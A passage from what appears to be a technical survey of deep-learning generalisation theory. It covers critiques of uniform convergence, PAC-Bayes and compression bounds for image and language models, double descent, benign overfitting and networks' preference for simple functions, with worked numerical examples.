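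Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions around the training data. The distortions rarely affect new points, so the network generalises, but a uniform guarantee has to count them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from artificial data with a convenient symmetry, and there is no obvious way to turn a set of photographs into a mirrored set that is equally likely to occur. They also say that their results do not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

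### Ways around the mirrored sample

Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020) that the guarantee can apply to a simpler surrogate with nearly the same answers, instead of the trained classifier itself. In the linear example, one such surrogate keeps the weight on the signal and sets the noise weights to zero. It has one parameter, so uniform convergence gives it a small bound. The original classifier disagrees with it on about one new example in 25,000, and adding this disagreement rate to the surrogate's bound gives a small bound for the original.

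Nagarajan and Kolter had already mentioned this surrogate, but they thought a bound for it would not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. The two positions are compatible, because uniform convergence explains the surrogate's low error and a separate calculation, using the distribution of the noise, explains why the extra weights do no harm. The reply shows that the method can still work in principle, but it doesn't provide a bound for an image classifier, because nobody knows how to separate a real network's weights into a simple part and harmless noise.

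The mirrored sample breaks the guarantee because its error is much higher than the population error. Users care about the opposite failure, where population error is much higher than training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that a one-sided bound, which rules out only that failure, could therefore still be small. But they point out that existing techniques limit the difference in both directions, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

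In linear regression, theorists have avoided the problem by considering only models that fit the sample perfectly. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro studied a case with more features than examples and noisy answers. As the data grow, the perfect fit with the smallest weights approaches the lowest possible error. This can be proved with a guarantee that covers only perfect fits with weights up to that size, but not with a two-sided guarantee that covers all models with weights up to that size. The mirrored sample is then no obstacle, because the classifier trained on the original sample does not fit the mirrored one. Frederic Koehler and the same three researchers extended the approach in 2021 to more general classes of linear models with normally distributed inputs. Nobody has yet obtained a comparable result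 for the kind of deep networks used on photographs.

### Limits on any tight bound

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound for overparameterised models can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the population error for every learning algorithm and every source of data.

No measure computed only from a trained network and its training data can estimate test error accurately in every case, for a reason similar to the no-free-lunch argument. Suppose a trained network labels its whole training set correctly, and the class also contains a second network that agrees with it on the training set but disagrees on half of all other inputs. The trained network's population error is zero if its own labels are the true ones, and about 50% if the second network's are. The measure has the same value in both cases, because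 the trained network and the training data are the same, so it must differ from the true error by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. This applies to margins, norms, flatness and any combination of them.

A bound can also use knowledge of the learning algorithm, but Gastpar and colleagues showed that this does not fully solve the problem. If an algorithm learns well from certain sources of data, no bound for it can be tight on all sources.

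Under these theorems, a bound could still be tight for photographs without being tight for random labels. But the theorems imply that such a bound needs an assumption about which sources of data are likely, and a formula computed only from the weights and the training set does not include one. A later paper from the same group, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2024), showed that tight bounds exist for algorithms whose loss changes little when the training data change slightly.

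## Bounds that give meaningful numbers

Gastpar and colleagues' theorems allow a bound to be tight on photographs if it includes an assumption about which data are likely. PAC-Bayes bounds express such an assumption as a preference among models, which the researcher sets before seeing the data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term for guarantees that hold with high probability, and "Bayes" refers to Bayesian statistics, which also starts from a preference of this kind. Since 2017, researchers have used these bounds to prove that some very large networks do better than random guessing. In a few cases, the bound is within several percentage points of the measured error.

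### Unequal prices

The classical bound for a finite class gives every model an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ, but the proof works with unequal shares too. Let P(h) be the share of model h, with all shares adding up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality may then fail for h with probability δ · P(h), so we set exp(−2nt²) = δ · P(h) and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

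R(h) − R_train(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If every model has the share 1/|H|, this is the same as the finite-class bound. Otherwise, models with a large share get a smaller bound and the rest get a larger one.

One way to set the shares is to encode each model as a string of bits, such that no model's string is the beginning of another's. A model whose string is C bits long gets the share 2^(−C), and these shares never add up to more than 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.693 · C, so it depends on the length of the model's own string instead of the size of the class.

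For the spam filter with ten features, 10,000 training emails and 95% confidence, equal shares mean that each filter takes 352 bits and the bound on its gap is 11.1 percentage points. Suppose we instead use ten bits to mark which features have nonzero weights, 32 bits for the threshold, and 32 bits for each nonzero weight. A filter that uses two features then takes 106 bits, and its bound falls to 6.2 points. A filter that uses all ten takes 362 bits, and its bound rises only from 11.1 to 11.3 points.

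The guarantee holds only if the code is chosen before seeing the data. Someone choosing it after training could pick a code that describes the trained filter in one bit, and the resulting bound would not be valid. A bad code chosen beforehand still gives a valid bound, but one too high to be useful.

### Randomised networks on MNIST

A network often works about as well if its weights shift slightly, so most of their digits are unnecessary. PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this by covering a randomised network, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. P is now a distribution fixed in advance, while Q may depend on the training data:

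average R ≤ average R_train + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q departs from P, and is the average of ln(Q/P) over the same networks. Suppose P spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1. If training narrows the weight to a range of width 0.02, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. If any value in a range of width 0.5 works, the divergence is only ln 4, or 1.4. A flat solution therefore gives a smaller divergence than a sharp one.

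Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network with about 471,000 parameters to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images. Then they adjusted the mean and spread of each weight to make the bound as low as possible. The divergence was 5,144, or about 0.01 per weight. The randomised network had a training error of 2.8%, so the formula above gives an error bound of 24%. A sharper version gave 16.1%. The randomised network's test error was 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%.

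When they trained the same design on random labels, the divergence rose to about 200,000 and the bound exceeded 100%. This is the kind of measure Zhang and colleagues had asked for, one that differs between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones.

### Compressed image networks

Wenda Zhou and colleagues applied the description-length version to ImageNet in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019). They removed many of a network's weights and stored the rest at low precision, which gave an upper bound of 96.5% on the error rate. This was the first meaningful bound for a problem of that size, but it proved only that the network did better than guessing among the 1,000 classes, which gives an error rate of 99.9%. Networks of that kind actually misclassify roughly 40% of the images.

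In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues shortened the description of the network by restricting training. They let the weights move only along a limited number of random directions, so a short list of low-precision numbers is enough to reconstruct the network. Their bound on the error was about 58% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 bound fell to about 35% when the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, because the description then has to cover only the changes to those weights. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have an error of about 5%.

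### Language models

Language models pose two further problems. Their loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct next token a probability close to zero, and the tokens in a document are not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues limited the loss by smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction, and dealt with the dependence between tokens by counting whole documents as examples. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, they obtained a bound of about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing.

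Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that a language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Bounds that count each document as one example therefore need more than hundredfold compression, which badly damages the model. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, which made the number of examples much larger and gave meaningful bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. This also changed the guarantee, which now limits the average loss if the next token were redrawn for each context in the training text, but does not cover new documents.

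Finzi and colleagues tightened this bound. Let C be the model's description length per training token, measured in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. Leaving out a negligible term for the confidence level, C is the number of parameters per token, times the bits per parameter, times 0.693. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss of the compressed and smoothed model is at most

training loss + C · ln V + Σ · √C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

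Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, √(2C) comes from the smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the loss added by storing the weights at low precision. The largest term in the older bound was proportional to √C. Replacing √C with C makes this term smaller because C is well below 1.

They tested the formula on the Pythia models, whose training text is public, using checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter and storing each weight in 4 bits. C is then 0.14. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000, the terms are roughly:

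- C · ln V: 1.5 nats
- Σ · √C: 0.1 nats, using their fitted formula for Σ
- √(2C): 0.5 nats
- quantisation gap: 0.1 nats

The total adds 2.2 nats to a training loss of about 2 nats, giving a bound of about 4.2 nats. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 4.2 nats to choosing among about 70. Random guessing would choose among all 50,000.

The bound falls as models grow because the training loss, the loss variation and the quantisation gap all shrink. By the fitted formula, the variation term was about 0.3 nats for the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. But the two largest terms, which make up 2.0 of the 2.2 nats, don't change if the bits per parameter and tokens per parameter stay the same, so the measured improvement in the guaranteed gap is small.

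Finzi and colleagues get a larger improvement by calculating the description length from the training curve instead of the weights. In their scheme, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each token in a code based on the current network's predictions, and both then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained network. The total length of the transmission, minus the length of the text when coded with the trained network's predictions, gives an estimate of the information in the network.

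This estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per training token falls as models grow. It gives worse bounds than 4-bit storage for all the Pythia models, but should give better ones above 20 to 30 billion parameters if the trend continues.

### Prompts as short descriptions

If we take a trained language model as given, we only have to describe what the user adds to it. The shortest addition is a prompt. Victor Akinwande and colleagues showed in 2023 that a second language model can be used to measure a prompt's complexity, which is ln(1/P) if the model assigns the prompt probability P. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports that the resulting bounds for classifying ImageNet photographs were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

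Madras and colleagues tried this with far fewer examples. They searched for prompts that detect hate speech in online comments. Each prompt's penalty in the bound was its negative log-probability under a language model that was given a short description of the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a penalty of 17.4 nats. Its error on 160 examples was 13.1%, and the bound was 46.8% with 90% confidence. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a penalty of 83.3 nats, and its bound would be about 95% with the same number of examples. The short prompt also had the lower test error, 11.2% against 14.1%, but one pair of prompts is weak evidence that prompts with smaller penalties do better.

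### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known solutions or code with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first meaningful bounds for such training with a model of more than a billion parameters. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about four billion.

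They used a three-stage procedure:

1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using an adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies the frozen base model. The bound places no limit on this adapter's size.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher on answers that the student itself wrote, which is a form of distillation. The student's update has only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. A fixed random recipe turns these into changes to the weights.
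3. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result.

The final updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than one kilobyte. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Distillation helped because the bound penalises only the size of the final update, however complicated the search that led to it. Training the tiny update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bound on accuracy by 15 points on average.

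Random sampling is a further difficulty because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model by adding random noise to every possible token's score at each step and choosing the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the usual probabilities. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to both the prompts and the noise.

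With n training prompts, s sampled answers to each and an update of C bits, the accuracy on new prompts is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

training accuracy − (1 + 1/√s) · √( (C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The term 2 ln C accounts for marking where the description ends. With 10,000 prompts, 100 answers to each and δ = 0.05, an update of 100 bits gives a numerator of 69.3 + 9.2 + 3.7 = 82.2. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.064, and multiplying by 1.1 gives 0.071, so the bound's margin is 7 percentage points. For an update of 1,000 bits, the numerator is 710.7 and the margin is 21 points. An update of 7,726 bits, the size that Zhu and colleagues needed for mathematics, would give a margin of 57 points.

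They reduced the penalty by using hundreds of thousands of prompts or more. The last column below follows from their formula and the published sizes. It includes 2.2 points added because they measured accuracy on a random 4,096 prompts instead of all of them.

| Task | Prompts | Update in bits | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
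| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with the reported result that the bounds lie within 6 to 11 points of the fine-tuned students' accuracy. The bounds also exceed the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so training provably improved performance on new prompts from the same source. The largest gain was on database queries, where the base model scored close to zero. That task requires a strict answer format, so part of the gain may come from learning the format rather than how to write better queries.

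### Certifying the model in use

Most of these guarantees cover a randomised or heavily compressed network rather than the one people would normally use. This matters less for Zhu and colleagues' student models, which are usable, and for 4-bit language models, which are common in practice. But Dziugaite and Roy's randomised network made almost twice as many mistakes as the original.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, avoid changing the original network. They train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, for which a good bound is available. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is also wrong or where the two disagree, so

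error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring how often the surrogate and the original network disagree requires new inputs but no labels. On MNIST, a surrogate with a 40-byte update had a bound of 2.45%. The limit on disagreement added one percentage point, so the bound for the original network was 3.45%.

The researchers tried several kinds of surrogate. One kind is trained on a subset of the examples, and the rest are used to estimate its error. If the subset is random, this is an ordinary test on held-out data. If an algorithm called Pick-To-Learn selects the examples, the bound has to be looser to account for the selection. All the bounds in the table hold with 99% confidence.

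| Surrogate | Bound for the MNIST network | Bound for the CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Small compressed update | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Trained on a subset chosen by Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Randomised weights | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Measured test error of the original | 0.50% | 5.84% |

A bound based on weight norms exceeded 100 million percent on MNIST. The surrogate bounds are far better, but Bazinet and colleagues first trained the compressed and randomised surrogates on 20% of the MNIST training data or at least half of the CIFAR-10 data. The bounds penalised only changes made after that. On CIFAR-10, the compressed update hardly improved the surrogate after this first stage, if at all. Its bound therefore mostly reflects how well an already trained network performed on data it had not seen.

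Another way to keep the original model is to describe its internal activity instead of its weights. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They record which features occur in a sample of text. Their bound includes a penalty for the choice of that set, plus the loss caused by replacing the internal state with its reconstruction.

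For GPT-2 Small, the bound on the loss was 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters, the bound was 13.60, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.43.

These certificates give little support to the idea that sparse features explain generalisation. Each token activates only 64 features, but the set in the bound contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features in GPT-2's dictionary, or more than 99%. This set added almost the same amount to the bound for English text (6.96 bits) as for random tokens (6.95 bits). The total bound was much higher for random tokens, mainly because the measured loss was higher.

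The penalty is also larger than necessary, because the formula uses a rough upper limit on the number of possible sets. An exact count of the ways to leave out 177 features would lower the penalty from 7.0 bits to about 1.4.

### What a held-out set would give

In most of these studies, a held-out test set would have given a tighter guarantee for the same model:

- Bazinet and colleagues set aside roughly 10,000 images to measure disagreement. With labels, these images would have given bounds of about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.4% on CIFAR-10.
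- Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used 70,000 new text sequences. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would have added less than 0.1 bits to its measured loss.
- Zhu and colleagues could have tested each student on 4,096 new prompts with 64 answers to each. By the formula they give for new test data, the guarantee would have cost 2.4 points instead of 6 to 11.

In the last case, each stage of training took 200 steps with 64 prompts per step. Even if both stages and all three learning rates used different prompts, more than four fifths of the prompts in every domain were never used in training. Testing the student on those prompts would show whether it had overfitted, so the bound isn't needed for that, although the paper presents it as a way to verify models before deployment.

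One argument for using these bounds instead of a test set is that held-out data can be expensive. Bazinet and colleagues need only unlabelled inputs, which are often much cheaper. Bounds computed from the training set also leave all the labelled data available for training, which matters most when there are few examples. But the bounds are weakest when there are few examples, as with the 46.8% for the hate-speech prompt.

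A PAC-Bayes or compression bound also covers every model in the class at once, so a researcher can try any number of models and choose the one with the lowest bound. Madras and colleagues used their bound this way when searching for prompts. A test set's guarantee, by contrast, gradually weakens with repeated use.

### Taking the pretrained model as given

The bounds for prompts and small updates include no complexity penalty for the billions of weights in the pretrained model. This is valid for any pretrained model that doesn't depend on the examples used in the bound. The bounds do not explain why the pretrained model is good, or why such a small change is enough to improve it. They can still help a company that adapts an existing model, which mainly needs to know whether the adaptation has overfitted.

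That condition is hard to check for a public data set. Zhu and colleagues took their mathematics problems from a collection that was online before Qwen3.5 came out. If the base model had already trained on them, its accuracy on these problems could be too high, and the bound would not hold for new ones. A test set from the same collection would have the same flaw. The bounds also stop applying when users ask different kinds of questions. For new domains, Zhu and colleagues use labelled test data, so the bound no longer includes a penalty term for description length.

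This objection does not apply to Finzi and colleagues' bound, because its complexity term includes every weight in the model. However, the bound covers only new tokens that follow contexts from the training data.

### Whether a tight bound explains anything

A tight bound need not explain why a network generalises, since test error plus a margin for sampling error is also a tight bound. Lotfi and colleagues argued in 2022 that a bound can help to explain generalisation only if its prior, the initial weighting of possible networks, is fixed independently of the training data. By that standard, most of the tightest results for images explain little, because their priors are trained on part of the data and most of the learning happens at that stage.

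In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) object more generally that a bound shows low complexity is sufficient for a small gap, but not that it is necessary. The gap depends only on the trained model, the training set and the source of the data. The bound also depends on the choice of code, so two researchers using different codes would calculate different bounds for the same network. A high bound may therefore only mean that nobody has found a good code.

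This is a strong argument against treating description length as the cause of low error. PAC-Bayes measures also failed to track test error when researchers changed the optimiser or other training settings. But the successful bounds are still informative. If someone fixes the code in advance and then finds a short description that fits hundreds of thousands of examples, the fit is very unlikely to be due to chance. This shows that the data contain a pattern simple enough for the code to express and that the compressed model has captured much of it. Dziugaite and Roy's bound failed on random labels, as it should, because there was no pattern to capture.

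The bounds do not explain why photographs and text allow such short descriptions, or why ordinary training finds models that compress well. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result. The training curve shows that the model has absorbed little information per token, but their theory does not explain the curve's shape.

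## Solvable models and the preference for simple functions

To study why ordinary training finds models that compress well, theorists often replace the network with a model simple enough that they can calculate its test error. Linear regression and kernel methods are the main examples. These models reproduce several results that seemed peculiar to large networks, including a test error that falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows.

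### Double descent

Textbooks traditionally draw test error as a U-shaped function of model size, because a small model misses part of the pattern and a large one fits the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the size at which a model fits the training set perfectly. Test error peaked near that size and then fell again, often below the bottom of the U, a pattern they called double descent.

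In one of their experiments, they fitted a weighted sum of random features to 10,000 MNIST digits, and the error peaked at about 10,000 features. In another, they trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The error peaked near 40,000 parameters, because the network had to fit ten class scores for each digit.

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve for modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, and test error peaked at about the width where the networks could just fit the training set. They defined a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error, and proposed that the peak occurs when this is close to n. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network's test error can also fall, rise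 and fall again during a single run. Some translation models even did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000, because 18,000 was close to the most they could fit.

The peak was much smaller with correct labels, and stopping training early usually removed it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such training choices may explain why scaling studies of language models generally show no double descent. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), later work produced curves with any number of peaks by varying the data and the algorithm's inductive bias.

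### The minimum-norm solution

Beyond the peak, many models fit the training set perfectly, so the test error depends on which one the algorithm picks. Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on a single example, with features 2 and 1 and answer 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it exactly.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | w₁² + w₂² | Prediction for a new example with features 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
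| (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 25 | 5 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |

The weights (2, 1) are the smallest that fit the example, which makes them the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent finds them if it starts from zero, because every step adds a multiple of the example's features, (2, 1), and the only multiple that fits is (2, 1) itself. With the examples as the rows of a table X and their answers in y, the minimum-norm solution is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, provided there are at least as many features as examples and no row is a combination of the others. The preference for small weights comes from the algorithm and its starting point, since no penalty for large weights was added.

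### Why the error peaks

Now suppose the true answers are a linear function of d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, plus noise with variance σ². The noise in the training answers distorts the learned weights. On new examples, this adds

σ² × (1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

to the average squared error, where the s values are the singular values of X, which describe how strongly it stretches different directions. When the table is nearly square, the smallest singular value is close to zero and the sum becomes huge, for the same reason that linear discriminant analysis has a peak in its learning curve. Averaging over training sets gives

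- σ² × d/(n − d − 1) if d is less than n − 1
- σ² × n/(d − n − 1) if d is greater than n + 1.

The noise term therefore rises steeply as d approaches n and falls beyond it. But with independent features the second descent is not very useful, because n examples carry information about the signal in only n directions. With ten times as many features as examples, the minimum-norm solution misses 90% of the signal on average.

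More features help when they carry overlapping information. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) plots double descent for a linear model in which each feature is the right answer plus its own random noise. The table shows the calculated error for such a model with 100 training examples. The answers and all the noise have a variance of 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in the last column.

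| Features | Noise term, independent features | Total error, noisy copies of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.040 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 98 | 98 | 1.0 |
| 110 | 11 | about 0.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.0012 |

In the last column, the lowest error before the peak is 0.040, while the error with 1,000 features is 0.0012. The minimum-norm solution spreads its weights over all the features, so the noise in the separate features largely cancels out. The best possible predictor, built with knowledge of how the features arise, would have an error of 0.0010.

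### One curve or two

Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argued in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that some published double descent curves combine changes in two quantities. Belkin and colleagues had also shown double descent for random forests. They first let a single tree grow more leaves until it fitted the training set, then added more trees. The second descent began when they started adding trees. Averaging more trees has long been known to reduce error, so the curve consists of two familiar curves placed end to end.

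In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Up to d = n, each new feature gives the model another direction to fit. After that, the model still fits only n directions, and new features change which ones. Curth and colleagues therefore replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters, measured on test inputs, and the curves returned to the traditional U shape.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied a similar measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for new images. This removes the apparent conflict with the textbook curve. But the effective number of parameters adds up the squared weights of the training answers in each prediction, and these also determine how much of the answers' noise reaches the prediction. The measure is therefore close to the noise term itself, so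 a U-shaped curve against it is not very surprising. Someone choosing the size of a network would still need to know which sizes have a low effective number.

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses another count, the effective dimensionality of the training loss:

N = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

Here the λ values are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and α is a constant. A direction with high curvature counts as nearly one parameter and a flat direction as nearly zero. With α = 1, curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 give a total of about 1.9 parameters. Among models with almost no training loss, this number tracked test performance well. But it measures flatness, so Dinh and colleagues' objection that rescaling the weights can change the curvature also applies.

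### Fitting noise without harm

Even far beyond the peak, a model that fits noisy answers exactly has learned their errors. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this does no lasting harm.

Suppose the answer depends on one strong feature with variance 1. There are also a million weak features, each with variance one millionth, and 100 training examples.

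1. The minimum-norm solution puts most of its weight on the strong feature, but shrinks that weight by about 1%.
2. Each training answer still has an error left over, mostly noise. The weak features of one example have a combined squared length of about 1, and those of different examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore fit each leftover error by adding a multiple of that example's weak features to the weights, with almost no effect on the other examples.
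3. A new example's weak features are almost perpendicular to all 100 of these additions. Together they change its prediction by a random amount with a variance of only 0.0001σ².

The noise also disturbs the strong weight slightly, which adds about 0.01σ² to the test error. The model fits every wrong answer exactly, but the noise raises its test error by only about 1% of σ². Noise has little effect on Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier for the same reason. With only 1,000 weak features of the same total variance, the additions overlap more and raise the test error by about 0.1σ².

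For the general case, Bartlett and colleagues sort the directions in the data by variance and treat the first k as strong. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ² × (k/n + n/R), where R = (sum of the weak variances)² / (sum of their squares).

R is the effective number of weak directions, a million in the example. Overfitting is benign if there are far fewer strong directions than examples, far more weak directions than examples, and a total variance small enough that the fit does not shrink the signal much. If there are infinitely many directions and their variances fall as i^(−α), no α above 1 meets these conditions, however large the training set. The variances have to fall almost as slowly as they can while still having a finite sum.

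In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Neil Mallinar and colleagues therefore distinguished a middle case, tempered overfitting, in which the harm from noise neither disappears nor grows without limit as data are added. With variances that fall as i^(−α), the error approaches ασ², while the best possible error is σ². Overfitting by the nearest-neighbour rule is also tempered. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, about 10% of new images get a wrong label from their neighbour, even with unlimited data.

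Mallinar and colleagues found that real networks trained until they fit noisy labels are often tempered too, and that stopping training early can make them benign. This agrees with the random-label experiments, where test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" more loosely, for any model that can fit pure noise and still generalises well on structured data. Ordinary networks meet that definition, but the noise they fit may still harm their predictions.

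### Learning curves from a spectrum

A kernel method, which scores a new image by its similarity to each training image, is equivalent to linear regression on a possibly infinite list of features. We can choose these features to be uncorrelated. Their variances λ₁, λ₂, … are called the spectrum. The true rule is then a sum of the same features, each scaled to variance 1, with coefficients v₁, v₂, ….

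Between 2020 and 2023, several groups derived a formula for the average test error. With n examples and no penalty on the weights, the method learns a share Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of each component, where κ is the number that makes all the shares add up to n. The average squared error is approximately

n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × ( Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ² )

The bracket contains the part of the rule that the method has not learned, plus the noise. The factor in front accounts for overfitting and reproduces the earlier results. With d equal variances it is d/(d − n), which grows without bound as d approaches n. With variances that fall as i^(−α), it approaches α.

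The formula may also explain why learning curves follow power laws. Roughly, n examples are enough to learn the first n components. If there is no noise and the squared coefficients fall as i^(−1.3), the error from the remaining components is proportional to n^(−0.3), so ten times as much data halves the error. An exponent of 0.3 is within the range that Hestness and colleagues measured for real tasks.

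Abdulkadir Canatar and colleagues found in 2021 that predictions of this kind closely matched measured learning curves for kernel regression on MNIST. But researchers usually estimate the coefficients from the labels of a whole data set, so the formula is useful for explaining a curve but not for forecasting one from a small sample.

### Lazy and rich training

The formula applies to some neural networks as well. If the weights hardly move during training, the network's output is nearly linear in the changes to its weights. Training on squared error is then equivalent to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel:

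k(x, x′) = (gradient of the score for x) · (gradient of the score for x′)

Two images are similar under this kernel if the same small change to the weights raises both scores. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a very wide network can end up in this "lazy" regime or in a "rich" one where its internal features change. The regime depends on the size of the starting weights and outputs. In an experiment the paper reproduces, a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's outputs are multiplied by 30, the loss falls but the weights hardly move. When they are multiplied by 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions of the smaller network's three units.

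The lazy theory leaves out this feature learning, so it often overestimates how much data a network needs. Researchers have proved that fully nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on artificial tasks where the answer depends on a few of many input directions.

This also limits what we can learn from the theory about scaling exponents. Simon and colleagues list several proposed explanations, including the dimension of the data and power laws hidden in the task, but conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings from properties of the data and the network. The exponents may also depend on the network's design and the optimiser.

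### Random weights and simple functions

Another way to study the preference for simple functions is to ignore training and ask what a network with random weights computes. Suppose a spam filter has two yes/no features, a link and an unknown sender, and labels an email spam when b + w₁ × link + w₂ × unknown is positive. There are 16 ways to label the four possible emails. If b, w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the probabilities are:

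| Type of rule | Number of rules | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every email the same label | 2 | 27.7% |
| Depends on one feature | 4 | 4.8% |
| Treats one email differently from the other three | 8 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Depends on whether exactly one feature is present | 2 | 0% |

With equal chances, each rule would have a probability of 6.25%. The two simplest rules together account for 55%.

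Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found a much stronger version of this effect in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018). Each input to their small networks consisted of seven yes/no values, so there were 128 possible inputs and about 3.4 × 10^38 ways to label them. Random weights produced some labelings many orders of magnitude more often than if all labelings were equally likely, and those labelings were highly compressible.

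The preference for simple functions matters for learning only if training preserves it. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). They trained networks many times and recorded how often training produced each labelling of a set of test images. They compared these frequencies with the estimated probability of getting the same labelling from random weights that fit the training data, and found a strong correlation.

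The match is only approximate, and experiments without gradient descent also found cases where training did clearly better than random fits. The results suggest that much of the preference is present before training and the optimiser adds to it. A preference for simple functions helps only if the true rule is fairly simple, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

### The marginal-likelihood bound

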